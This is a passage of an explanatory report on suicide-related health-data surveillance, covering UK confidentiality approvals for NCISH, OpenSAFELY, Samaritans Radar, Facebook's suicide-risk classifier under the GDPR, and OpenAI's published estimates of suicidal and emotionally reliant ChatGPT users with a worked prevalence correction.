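An organisation that is allowed to set aside confidentiality must still comply with data protection law. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it needs a legal basis for using personal data and a further condition for using health data. NHS England's *Those completing surveys or questionnaires* describes a patient survey that relies on official authority under Article 6(1)(e) and on health or social care under Article 9(2)(h), in addition to section 251 approval. A private company must also comply with the GDPR, but usually cannot rely on official authority.

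UK data protection law covers only living people. The Multicentre Study's patients were alive when they came to hospital, so the study needs a GDPR basis as well as section 251 approval. The people in NCISH's files have died, so confidentiality is their main legal protection, though data protection law still covers any living relatives mentioned in the files.

### The Confidentiality Advisory Group

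Anyone who wants section 251 approval applies to the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG), an independent committee of volunteers. Some members are experts in health or research, and others are lay people with experience as a patient or carer, according to the Health Research Authority's *New volunteers for confidential patient information advice group*. After CAG gives its advice, the Health Research Authority, a public body that oversees health research, makes the final decision on research applications, and the health secretary decides on other uses, such as audits of hospital care.

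An application must serve a medical purpose, which includes preventive medicine, research and the management of health services, and it must either be in the public interest or improve patient care. There must also be no practicable way to do the work with consent or anonymised data, given the cost and the technology available. NCISH cannot ask people who have died for consent, and anonymous death records would not tell it which hospital to contact. The case is less clear for self-harm patients because staff could ask some of them, but many leave hospital early or in distress, which makes it difficult to ask everyone.

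To get approval, applicants must show that their data security meets NHS standards, and research also needs a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. They must report annually to keep it. Freeguard's *How can we ensure public data is shared in the public interest?* notes that applicants must also involve members of the public and ask them whether the use of data is acceptable. CAG publishes its minutes and a register of applications. The Health Research Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group meetings and minutes* (2025) lists 18 full meetings in 2025, and outsiders can apply to observe. Applicants now attend the discussion of their own proposal. *What is changing for applicants seeking CAG approval, and why?* attributes this change to a successful pilot and to a government-commissioned review by the researcher Ben Goldacre.

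Patients in England can also register a National Data Opt-Out to tell the health service not to use their confidential information beyond their own care. It normally applies to data released under section 251. But NCISH and all three self-harm centres appear in NHS Digital's *Programmes to which the National Data Opt-Out should not be applied*, so they can use the records of people who opted out. NCISH justifies its exemption in *Data security* by citing the "overriding public interest in improving safety in clinical services."

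The exemption prevents gaps in the data that might hide a failing hospital. It also means that someone who opted out specifically to keep their psychiatric history private has no say in this use of it. The case for overriding such a refusal is strongest when the research examines the institution that provided the care, which might otherwise benefit from the missing cases.

### One application, from request to decision

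In 2023, researchers at the University of Manchester asked to study suicides among people on probation. No national series of these deaths existed. The researchers wanted to match NCISH's records with those of HM Prison and Probation Service, and expected to find about 300 deaths between April 2019 and March 2025. The Health Research Authority's *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee* (2023) record the outcome of the request.

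Matching required each person's name, date of birth, date of death, gender, partial postcode and probation or prison number. The probation service would then replace the names with codes and send the linked file to NCISH, with yearly updates. The researchers would keep the date of birth, partial postcode and gender for the analysis. The file would be highly revealing even without names, because it could combine psychiatric diagnoses with offences, time in prison, self-harm in custody and family contact.

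CAG gave provisional support, but with five demands:

- proof that NCISH's data security met the national standard
- a statement of which organisation was legally responsible for the data
- a public notice for families and friends, explaining the project and promising to respect the opt-out
- publication of that notice on the relevant websites
- more consultation with patients and the public, about this particular linkage

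The first two were quickly settled when NHS England confirmed the security standard and the University of Manchester accepted responsibility. The researchers also drafted a notice and a plan for further consultation. They reported that, at a meeting with the probation service's lived experience team and the managers who work with people on probation, nobody objected when asked directly about using dead people's data without consent.

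The university agreed to publish the notice on a research page, but approval for NCISH's own site was still pending. The probation service could not say whether it would publish the notice, because it had never published one before. The researchers added that no other suicide support group was relevant. CAG said it was satisfied with all the answers, and in December 2023 a panel of five, including two lay members, recommended approval.

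The process improved the project, and the details are public. But the notice may have informed very few of the families of people who died on probation, because they are unlikely to browse a university's research pages. CAG could have required the probation service to publish the notice as a condition of approval, but it did not.

NCISH may keep records of people who opted out, but the probation study had to exclude them, so an exemption for a safety programme does not automatically extend to research that reuses its data. An opt-out can also come too late to have any effect. At the same meetings, CAG considered a study of baby deaths that would reuse hospital notes from an earlier inquiry. That inquiry had already removed the identifiers, so nobody could tell which parents had since opted out. CAG accepted this explanation.

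CAG has continued to press applicants on notices and opt-outs. In a cancer research case recorded in the Health Research Authority's *March 2025 Sub Committee CAG minutes* (2025), it wanted the notice to give the study's own opt-out more prominence than the national one.

### Sending code to the data

Approval by CAG does not determine where the data end up. The health service has often sent researchers a copy of the records and then has to trust them to follow the rules. The campaign group medConfidential objects to this practice. Its *NHS Digital Data Release Register* counts 2,489 files sent "unsafely" to University of Manchester projects of all kinds, not just those on suicide. The group also found that the university had received versions of the same dataset in the same month with and without the people who had opted out. Because the identifiers matched, anyone comparing the versions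 could have worked out who had opted out. MedConfidential does not allege that anyone did so, but it objects that the health service would have no means of knowing.

A secure research environment keeps records in one controlled system, where approved analysts can work on them. England's Department of Health and Social Care uses one for de-identified individual records and says it monitors and audits access.

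OpenSAFELY, which researchers at the University of Oxford and partners built during the pandemic, lets analysts study the general practice records of most people in England without browsing them. An analyst first writes a program and tests it on made-up data. OpenSAFELY then runs the program inside the data centres where the companies that supply doctors' software already store the records. The analyst receives only summary tables, which trained staff first check for small numbers and other details that could identify patients. A public log lists each program that has run, its project and when it ran, and the code also becomes public.

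Outsiders can therefore check whether a project kept to its approved purpose. If an analyst with permission to study antidepressant prescriptions also counted suicide attempts by postcode, the extra query would appear in the log. Such a system still needs a body like CAG to judge whether the purpose itself is a good one. OpenSAFELY also works mainly with coded entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, which are easier than free text to analyse without viewing the records.

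Even in a secure environment, linking data from different sources requires identifiers. In the probation study, someone had to match names from two organisations before anyone could analyse the data. By January 2024, OpenSAFELY (2024) had launched a new query language and was preparing to expand beyond COVID-19 research, so the emergency that justified its creation no longer justifies everything it might do.

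### Disputes over use and expansion

Critics also say that England collects detailed information about deaths but fails to act on it. *Mental health inpatient settings* (2025), by the national patient safety investigator HSSIB, examined how services learn from deaths on wards and within 30 days of discharge. Healthcare Management's *Healthcare system 'still not learning' from mental health inpatient deaths* reported the criticism and NHS England's reply, which pointed to new national standards of care and an improvement programme for every provider.

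NCISH's figures partly support both sides. In-patient suicides fell by 45% between 2013 and 2023, but have not fallen further since 2020. The share that took place on the ward rose from 36% in 2013–2016 to 47% in 2020–2023. Surveillance data cannot show how much of the decline was due to NCISH's recommendations, because wards also changed for other reasons.

The police data are now published less often and cover less of the population. OHID switched from monthly to quarterly reports in January 2025, after consulting users. New population estimates then caused more forces to fail the completeness check, and coverage fell from about 80% of the population to about 65% for the months from June 2025. OHID reports these gaps and indicates whether the missing areas usually have high or low suicide rates, so readers can judge the likely bias.

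NCISH plans to expand its database to include people who saw a psychiatric team in a general hospital or had a single assessment in an emergency department, since many people in crisis are now seen in these settings. This should fill a gap, but it will also add people who may never have thought of themselves as mental health patients.

NCISH is also restarting its collection of detailed data on homicides by mental health patients in England, which ended in 2018. Appleby and colleagues say that the government-funded work reflects public concern about patient care and aims to improve that care. The purpose is still safety, but the surveillance now also covers harm that patients do to others. If patients believed that confiding in a clinician could mark them as dangerous, some might disclose less, which would make both their care and the data worse.

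The government also plans a single patient record that would combine information from different parts of the health service. Participants at a meeting of advisers to the National Data Guardian, an independent watchdog for health data, raised the difficulty of deciding which staff should see which information. Section 251 remains in use, and NHS Digital's list of exempt programmes, updated in June 2026, includes new approvals from that year. A single record could make it easier to link self-harm to later deaths, but it would also extend what each permission to use the data allows.

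## Facebook and Samaritans Radar: scanning posts for people at risk of suicide

England's registers record people only after they have harmed themselves or died. Two private organisations tried to reach people earlier by scanning what they wrote online. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide helpline, launched Samaritans Radar for Twitter in October 2014 and withdrew it after nine days. In 2017, Facebook began using machine learning to find posts that suggested a risk of suicide, and it extended the system to most of the world, but not to the European Union.

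### Samaritans Radar

Anyone with a Twitter account could sign up for Samaritans Radar for free. The software searched the public tweets of every account the subscriber followed for words and phrases that might signal distress. The phrases came partly from academic research, according to Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014). When the software found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried. Those who said yes went to a page of advice on offering support.

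Samaritans cited a 2013 study that found an association between suicide rates and the rate of tweets from users who seemed to be at risk. But an association between rates does not show that a particular person who posts a worrying tweet is in danger.

The subscriber had agreed to the scanning, but the people whose tweets it covered had not. Responsible Data recounts that the charity's website assured subscribers it would not notify the people they followed. Subscribers could already see these tweets, as Samaritans argued, but Radar emailed them tweets they might have scrolled past, with a suicide charity's warning attached. Subscribers did not have to be friends with the people they followed, so a bully could sign up and learn when a target was at a low point.

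Many of the objections came from people with mental health problems, who used Twitter to support one another and said they would have to censor themselves. According to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, the app, which was meant to reach more people in crisis, was also discouraging some people from phoning the charity's helpline.

On 4 November the charity defended the app's legality in a statement quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014). It said that the app read only public tweets and that the charity was not the "data controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data and so carries most of the legal duties. Even if it were the controller, the charity said, an exemption would probably apply because "vital interests" were at stake.

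The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, rejected most of this in a letter of 19 December. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) prints the letter in full. Samaritans had set up and promoted the app, so it was the controller even though an agency had built the software. The system stored Twitter IDs, the flagged tweets and a running count of flags for each person followed. The ICO considered these personal data because they could easily lead back to individuals. It also thought some of the tweets very likely contained information about mental health, which the law treated as sensitive.

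The law had an exception for sensitive information that people had deliberately made public. The ICO answered that an organisation must still use public information fairly, and that few people would expect their words to trigger an email from Samaritans. It also doubted the app's accuracy. Most of the people who tested it had some connection to the project, and press reports suggested that only 4% of alerts concerned someone in distress.

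The ICO concluded that the app had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. No court tested this opinion, and the app was no longer running when the ICO gave it. Samaritans had suspended the app on 7 November and apologised a week later. It closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

### How Facebook found suicidal posts

Facebook had long let users report a friend's worrying post to its staff. In 2017 it added software to find posts that nobody had reported. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) explains that a list of keywords was not enough, because people who are not at risk also write, for example, that they have so much homework they want to kill themselves. The engineers therefore trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort text.

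Facebook used posts that friends had reported and reviewers had judged to be suicidal as positive examples. Choosing the negative examples was harder, and early versions of the software flagged too many harmless posts. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the breakthrough was to use, as negative examples, posts that friends had reported but reviewers had dismissed. These were full of the jokes and exaggerations that confused the software.

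The first version split each post into short pieces of text and gave each piece a weight, which was positive if the piece was more common in suicidal posts and negative if it was more common in the others. Together the weights gave the post a score, and a second classifier scored the comments beneath it. A "random forest", which averages the results of many decision trees, combined the two scores with other details such as the time of day and day of the week.

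Facebook later added neural networks that could recognise similar meanings in different words. It trained one of them using comments on posts that reviewers had escalated as possible emergencies. Friends of people in immediate danger tended to write "Tell me where you are", whereas "I'm here for you" was more common under less urgent posts.

If a post scored high enough, a trained reviewer read it. If the reviewer thought the person was at risk, Facebook showed that person helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. When the danger seemed imminent, staff could call the local emergency services. Facebook also used the software to prioritize the most urgent posts that friends had reported.

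Facebook called friends' reports and comments its strongest signal. Friends don't see chatbot conversations, so a provider would have to rely on what the user writes, though it usually has far more of that. The positive examples in Facebook's method were posts that friends had noticed, so good performance on similar posts would not show how many people it missed whose distress looked different. Outsiders also had no full definition of what counted as a case because, according to Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, Facebook never published its reviewers' precise criteria.

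### What Facebook disclosed about results

Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported that the software had led to more than 100 "wellness checks" in a month. These are visits by police or other emergency workers to see whether someone is safe. By September 2018, Card put the total at over 1,000. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said the company had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in a year, according to Advisory Board (2019), a health care research firm summarising a *New York Times* investigation.

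Those numbers measure activity, but do not show how many of the people were in danger, how many were better off after the visit or how many suicidal users the software missed. Rosen also said that reports the software marked as most urgent reached local authorities twice as fast as others, which is useful only if the software picked the right ones. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* notes that it was unclear what a wellness check involved, or whether Facebook gave emergency workers the user's location.

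Four police reports obtained by the *New York Times* suggested that the system did not always work as intended. Halsband and Heinrichs recount that in one case, a police officer made a woman undergo a mental health assessment although she repeatedly said that she did not intend to harm herself. Four reports are far too few to estimate an error rate, but Facebook had thousands of cases and was in a much better position to estimate one.

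Facebook considered the ethics of the system and consulted suicide prevention organisations. Its paper *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018) describes the competing values its staff had tried to balance. But Facebook was not an independent judge of its own product. Mason Marks, a legal scholar writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2018), contrasted Facebook's methods, which it protected as trade secrets, with medical research on predicting suicide, which ethics boards review and journals publish.

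Barnett and Torous made a similar criticism in a 2019 medical journal article, *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*. CBS News reported that they accused Facebook of lacking transparency and wanted it to meet the standards of clinical research, including informed consent and review by outside experts.

Toomey's *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy* called the demand for medical-style regulation "misguided and alarmist", but also wanted real data on whether the system worked. Those data matter to Toomey's argument because an imperfect tool is worth having only if it does more good than harm. A 2022 review, *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, still listed the effect on suicide rates as a question for large, well-designed studies.

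Halsband and Heinrichs approach the problem through the duty to rescue. A passer-by who finds a man about to jump from a bridge ought to try to stop him. A bridge maintenance company whose safety cameras happen to show people climbing the railing is in a different position, because it would have to pay for a rescue service. They conclude that Facebook had no duty to run its system and deserved no special moral credit for running it, although private companies can help if they follow rules that respect users' autonomy. A chatbot provider would have a stronger duty if its product had contributed to a user's distress, as would a company that had built the railing too low.

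In September 2021, Facebook added a notice to both of its 2018 articles, warning that they might be outdated and that its algorithms were not intended to diagnose anyone. It referred readers to its Safety Center for current information.

### Why Facebook left out the European Union

When Facebook extended the system beyond the United States in November 2017, Rosen's announcement excluded the EU "at present". In early 2019, the company approached Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, about a plan to scan posts on Facebook and Instagram and pass details of users at risk to police and voluntary organisations. According to the Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), Facebook relied on the "public interest" exemption in Article 9 of the GDPR.

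The regulator questioned the legal basis and the safeguards. In Newstalk's *Data Protection Commission intervened over schools rather extreme facial recognition plan*, the commissioner, Helen Dixon, said it had also suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities in Europe, which the company had not yet done. In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the software only to remove content that broke its rules, and the regulator had no significant concerns about this version.

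In the EU, Instagram could therefore scan for posts about self-harm and hide or delete them, but it could not send them to a reviewer who might offer help unless another user had reported them. In the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*, an Instagram executive said that regulators might consider such a review a "mental health assessment". Under this compromise, software still scanned Europeans' posts, and a person in distress could lose a post without being offered support. But the compromise did prevent a company employee from judging a user's state of mind and telling the police.

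The regulator's account describes no ban on the system, although *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) states that the EU banned it because Facebook lacked users' consent. In The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021), Dixon called the system a project that "needed further thinking and analysis" and said Facebook had accepted that view. The company was still consulting health authorities in February 2021, and it is unclear whether it has since brought the full system to the EU. The regulator never ruled on whether the public interest exemption applied.

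### When an inference counts as health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. A chatbot provider might say that it holds only conversations, not medical records, and that its software doesn't diagnose anyone. Facebook made a similar point about its reviewers, and one of its engineers told Card, "We're not doctors".

That argument is weak in Europe. The GDPR's definition of health data covers any personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health, whoever holds them. The EU's Court of Justice read the definition broadly in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), a case about a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. Customers gave only ordinary order details, such as a name and delivery address. The Court held that these details were health data because someone could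 infer from them what might be wrong with the customer. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke* describes this as a link made "by mental association or inference".

The Court thought it enough that the medicine was probably for the person who ordered it, even though a customer might have bought it for someone else. When Maya types that she wants to die, she reveals more about her health than someone who orders a packet of tablets. Her words are very likely health data before any software labels them, and a label such as "suicidal plan" attached to her account almost certainly is too.

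Under the same judgment, national law may let a company sue a competitor for breaching the GDPR, so a chatbot provider might face a challenge from a rival as well as from a regulator or a user. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* argues that this strengthens people's protection but may have unintended consequences for companies that handle data.

People mention sleep, medicines and moods in all kinds of conversations. If such a broad definition covers every such remark, a provider may need an exception under Article 9 merely to run an ordinary chatbot. The European Commission considered changing the treatment of sensitive data when it drafted amendments to the GDPR, but dropped the idea in November 2025, according to Newman (2025) in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. Negotiations over the other amendments continued in 2026. The Council of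 the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) dates from February, and the European Parliament was still working on the proposal in May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Some American states also have laws protecting inferred health data.

### Counting users and alerting relatives under Article 9

A provider would need an exception under Article 9 to count Maya in a monthly total of suicidal users, or to alert her sister when Maya describes a suicide plan. Publishing only the total does not avoid the rule, because software must first scan conversations tied to accounts.

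**Explicit consent** means that the user expressly agrees to a specific use and can refuse or withdraw. Accepting the terms of service is not enough. A provider could ask permission to include conversations in its count, though refusals might bias the result. Consent suits alerts better. Maya could name her sister at a calm moment and authorise both the scanning and the message. Samaritans Radar sought consent from the wrong person, the one who would receive the alerts rather than the one they were about.

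The vital interests exception covers emergencies, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It cannot justify a monthly count, which does not protect anyone in immediate danger. It is a doubtful basis for alerting Maya's sister while Maya is still typing, because the provider could ask Maya first. The exception would fit much better if Maya wrote that she had taken an overdose and then stopped replying. A provider cannot assume that every adult who describes a suicide plan is unable to consent, though it might argue that anyone in a suicidal crisis is. Even in an emergency, the exception would probably cover the call for help but not the routine scanning of everyone else's conversations that made the call possible.

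Facebook chose the exception for substantial public interest, which requires an EU or national law that provides the basis for using the data, keeps the use proportionate and protects the people concerned. Preventing suicide is plainly in the public interest, but that purpose is not enough without such a law. Britain, which kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU, has one in the Data Protection Act 2018, which sometimes allows organisations to use health data without consent to protect children and at-risk adults from harm, for example when asking for consent would defeat the purpose. A provider might be able to justify some alerts under a provision like this, but it would still have to show that scanning every user was necessary.

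The exception for public health also needs a basis in law, along with safeguards such as professional secrecy. It fits counting more naturally. A government could require providers to produce rates of suicidal conversations for a health authority, with strict limits on any other use. The Irish regulator's suggestion that Facebook consult public health authorities was sensible for this reason, though consultation alone would not have provided the missing legal basis. A message to Maya's sister is much harder to describe as public health because it concerns one person's safety, not a population's health.

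A provider that wants to count users without their consent may do better to rely on the exception for research and statistics. This exception also depends on EU or national law, but some countries already have such a law. Germany allows organisations to use health data for research or statistics without consent if the work requires it and their interest substantially outweighs the individual's. A provider would have to show that it meets these conditions while having a financial stake in the outcome, and would need safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

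The GDPR's preamble says that statistical work must not support decisions about any particular person. A provider that relied on the exception for statistics to count suicidal users could not use the same results to contact Maya's sister. It would need a separate exception for the alert, even if it used the same software for both purposes.

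## OpenAI's estimates of suicidal talk and emotional reliance in ChatGPT

OpenAI has estimated how many of its users are in a situation like Maya's. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Unlike Facebook's counts of emergency visits, this figure estimates how common the problem is, as ordinary public health surveillance does.

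### The rates published in October 2025

OpenAI published weekly percentages for three kinds of conversation. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (broader definition) |
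| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The suicide rate for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the rate for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Maya's third evening would count towards the user rate. Her two earlier evenings would count towards the message rate, but perhaps not the user rate.

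These rates aren't directly comparable with national survey figures. Platformer cites a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, but that figure covers self-reported thoughts over a whole year, whereas OpenAI looked for explicit planning or intent in a single week of chats. Comparing the two can't establish whether ChatGPT users are more suicidal than other people, let alone whether ChatGPT makes them so. Some may be using it because they have no other source of help. In SigmaLive's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT mental health data amid scrutiny*, Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology, said that AI can widen access to mental health support but has limitations.

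OpenAI defines its cases in what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the features of a sensitive conversation and to how ChatGPT should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed them. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs such as isolated delusions. The suicide taxonomy covers thoughts of suicide and self-harm, including signs that become clear only in combination. For emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to the meaning of dependence used here. However, the published rate is for "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which might include people whose lives are otherwise going well.

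OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable. If half the replies were desirable, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the reported agreement would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. These figures don't measure whether clinicians would agree on which users were suicidal, and OpenAI gave no equivalent figure for the labels behind its prevalence rates.

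In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide, and about 80% fewer in those showing emotional reliance. It did not publish how often such replies occurred in ordinary use before the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many suicidal users still received a poor reply.

### From flagged users to a total

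In a footnote, OpenAI warned of a tradeoff between precision (positive predictive value), the share of flagged people who are true cases, and recall (sensitivity), the share of true cases that the detector flags. To catch a useful share of rare cases, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms. The company compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

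OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, but an example with invented rates shows how much they matter. Suppose that 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week and that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, are true cases. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.5% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
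|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.08 million | 3.99 million | 5.07 million |
| Not flagged | 0.12 million | 794.81 million | 794.93 million |
| Total | 1.2 million | 798.8 million | 800 million |

The detector flags about 5.07 million people, of whom only 21% are true cases. Although it wrongly flags just one in 200 people who are not cases, that group is so large that it accounts for the other 79% of those flagged.

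Simply reporting the flagged share, 0.634%, would therefore exaggerate the problem more than fourfold. The Rogan-Gladen correction, a standard formula in epidemiology, removes the error. The flagged share is made up of true cases that the detector catches and other people whom it flags by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

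prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the true rate is (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which of the 5.07 million flags were correct.

Errors in the assumed specificity change the estimate much more than errors in the assumed sensitivity. An analyst who wrongly assumed a specificity of 99.6% would calculate a prevalence of 0.26%, or about 2.1 million people, from the same flagged share. Assuming 99.4% would give 0.04%, or roughly 300,000 people. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in either direction thus changes the estimate by almost 900,000 people. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would give a prevalence of 0.17%.

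OpenAI has not explained whether its 0.15% is the raw share that its system flagged or an estimate corrected for errors. If it is the raw share, the true rate depends on the detector's accuracy. The true rate would be about 0.06% if the detector had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, but higher than 0.15% if the detector missed many cases and rarely raised a false alarm. OpenAI was right to call its figures initial estimates that might change materially.

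No formula can correct an individual flag in this way. If the detector in the example flagged Maya, there would be a 21% chance that she was a true case. The provider can work out from the error rates that about four in five flags are wrong, but not which ones. To find out whether Maya's flag was correct, someone would have to read more of her conversations or ask her.

A provider could instead set a stricter threshold. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.95%, about 64% of flagged people would be true cases, but the detector would miss 480,000 suicidal users instead of 120,000. Either threshold could give a good estimate of the total after correcting for the detector's errors. Choosing between them becomes much harder when a flag can lead to a message to a parent or a call to the police.

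### What it takes to check a detector

The correction requires a reliable estimate of the detector's errors, so someone has to label conversations independently. The labeller doesn't need the user's name, but would normally have to read what the user wrote, which may itself identify the user.

Evaluators could label a random sample of users. To measure a specificity of about 99.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, they would need roughly 19,000 users who were not cases. Even then, the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%. The sample would also include only about 29 true cases, too few to measure sensitivity well.

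Labeling people whom the detector has flagged is far more efficient. With 1,000 of them, evaluators could estimate the share of true cases to within about 2.5 percentage points. In the example, this would put the rate of correctly detected cases between 0.12% and 0.15% of all users. But the loss of privacy would fall on people who are either suicidal or wrongly suspected of it, because evaluators would be reading their conversations. Evaluators would also still need to look for missed cases, which would make up only about one in 6,600 unflagged users.

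Providers can reduce this intrusion by asking users for permission or by writing artificial conversations. But the sample could be biased if some users refuse, and artificial conversations may lack the jokes, song lyrics and fiction that cause false alarms in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that error rates on its deliberately difficult test conversations do not represent average use.

Error rates can also change after the test. If a television drama prompted thousands of users to write stories about suicide, specificity would fall and the corrected rate would rise, even if nobody had become more suicidal. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the labelling periodically.

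An independent test gives some reason for concern about the general-purpose software that companies use to moderate content. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three such systems on 258 transcripts of counselling between people, which two members of the team had labelled by hand. Google's ShieldGemma caught 3% of the counsellors' harmful or inappropriate responses, OpenAI's moderation system caught 9% and Meta's Llama Guard caught 34%. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task caught 51%.

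These results show that software built for one case definition can fail badly on another. About 90% of the transcripts that Llama Guard flagged fell into a category for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, which is a normal part of counselling. The results do not show that OpenAI's prevalence detector misses most suicidal users. The test was about bad counselling, and nobody scored the systems on whether they recognised suicidal clients. OpenAI also did not say that it used its public moderation system to produce the prevalence rates.

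The test also shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction, which can correct a provider's total from an imperfect detector, isn't useful when the detector barely beats chance. Kim and colleagues reported that Llama Guard had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.509, while random guessing would score 0.5. At that accuracy, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen fraction is only about 0.018, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by 56. The multiplier for the detector in the worked example is 1.1.

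### Measuring dependence from ChatGPT's logs

Emotional reliance is harder to validate than suicidality because labellers have no agreed clinical definition. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab addressed this problem in two linked studies, published in March and April 2025. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the work to a lifelike voice feature that OpenAI introduced in May 2024. Early testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual and, when the testing ended, told it they would miss it.

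For the study of real users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers. Each used a language model to answer a question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers tested for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If any of these gave a positive result, the software ran narrower classifiers on the same conversation.

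The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million voice conversations without anyone reading them, which is also how Anthropic's Clio is designed to work. They kept only the labels, but linked them to internal user identifiers so that they could follow people over time. The labels were therefore pseudonymised rather than anonymous, and a record that an account often triggers the loneliness classifier is itself sensitive.

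The team compared a random sample of people who used the voice feature with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most triggered any given classifier rarely or never for the majority of classifiers, while a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would almost completely hide this small group.

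OpenAI also showed users a short survey and received 4,076 responses, including 1,743 from power users. Only about 400 people had both answered the survey and used mostly English, so the comparison of survey answers with classifier results is based on a small group. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for affection and for seeking support more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers measure something real. It does not establish that those people were harmed, since someone can consider a chatbot a friend and also have many human friends.

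Phang and colleagues had checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. Their survey was also limited because it was voluntary and appeared on ChatGPT's website, although the voice feature had at first been available only on phones. They considered the classifiers useful for describing patterns across many users, but warned that the classifiers were imprecise for individual conversations.

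### Why the logs could not show cause

Over about three months, most power users' emotional conversations stayed level or became less frequent, but a few users showed a clear increase. OpenAI could not determine why from the logs. If a user began talking to ChatGPT every night in November, the chatbot's warmth might have drawn them in, or their partner might have left them in October, and their usage record could look the same either way. OpenAI did not collect much of the background information that might have distinguished these explanations, and it had not randomly assigned a comparable group to a different version of the chatbot.

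Usage logs can mislead researchers about how voice affects users. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers found emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. When Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice, the difference did not recur, and text conversations contained the most emotional content overall. The researchers suspect that people who wanted an emotional conversation had been choosing voice.

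Phang and colleagues recruited volunteers for the experiment rather than quietly giving some ordinary users a warmer chatbot, as a provider could do. They argued that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, especially one that looks for harm. They obtained approval from an ethics board and each participant's explicit consent to analyse their data. For the study of the logs, the main safeguard they described was automation.

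### The randomised trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial. They asked each participant to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice).

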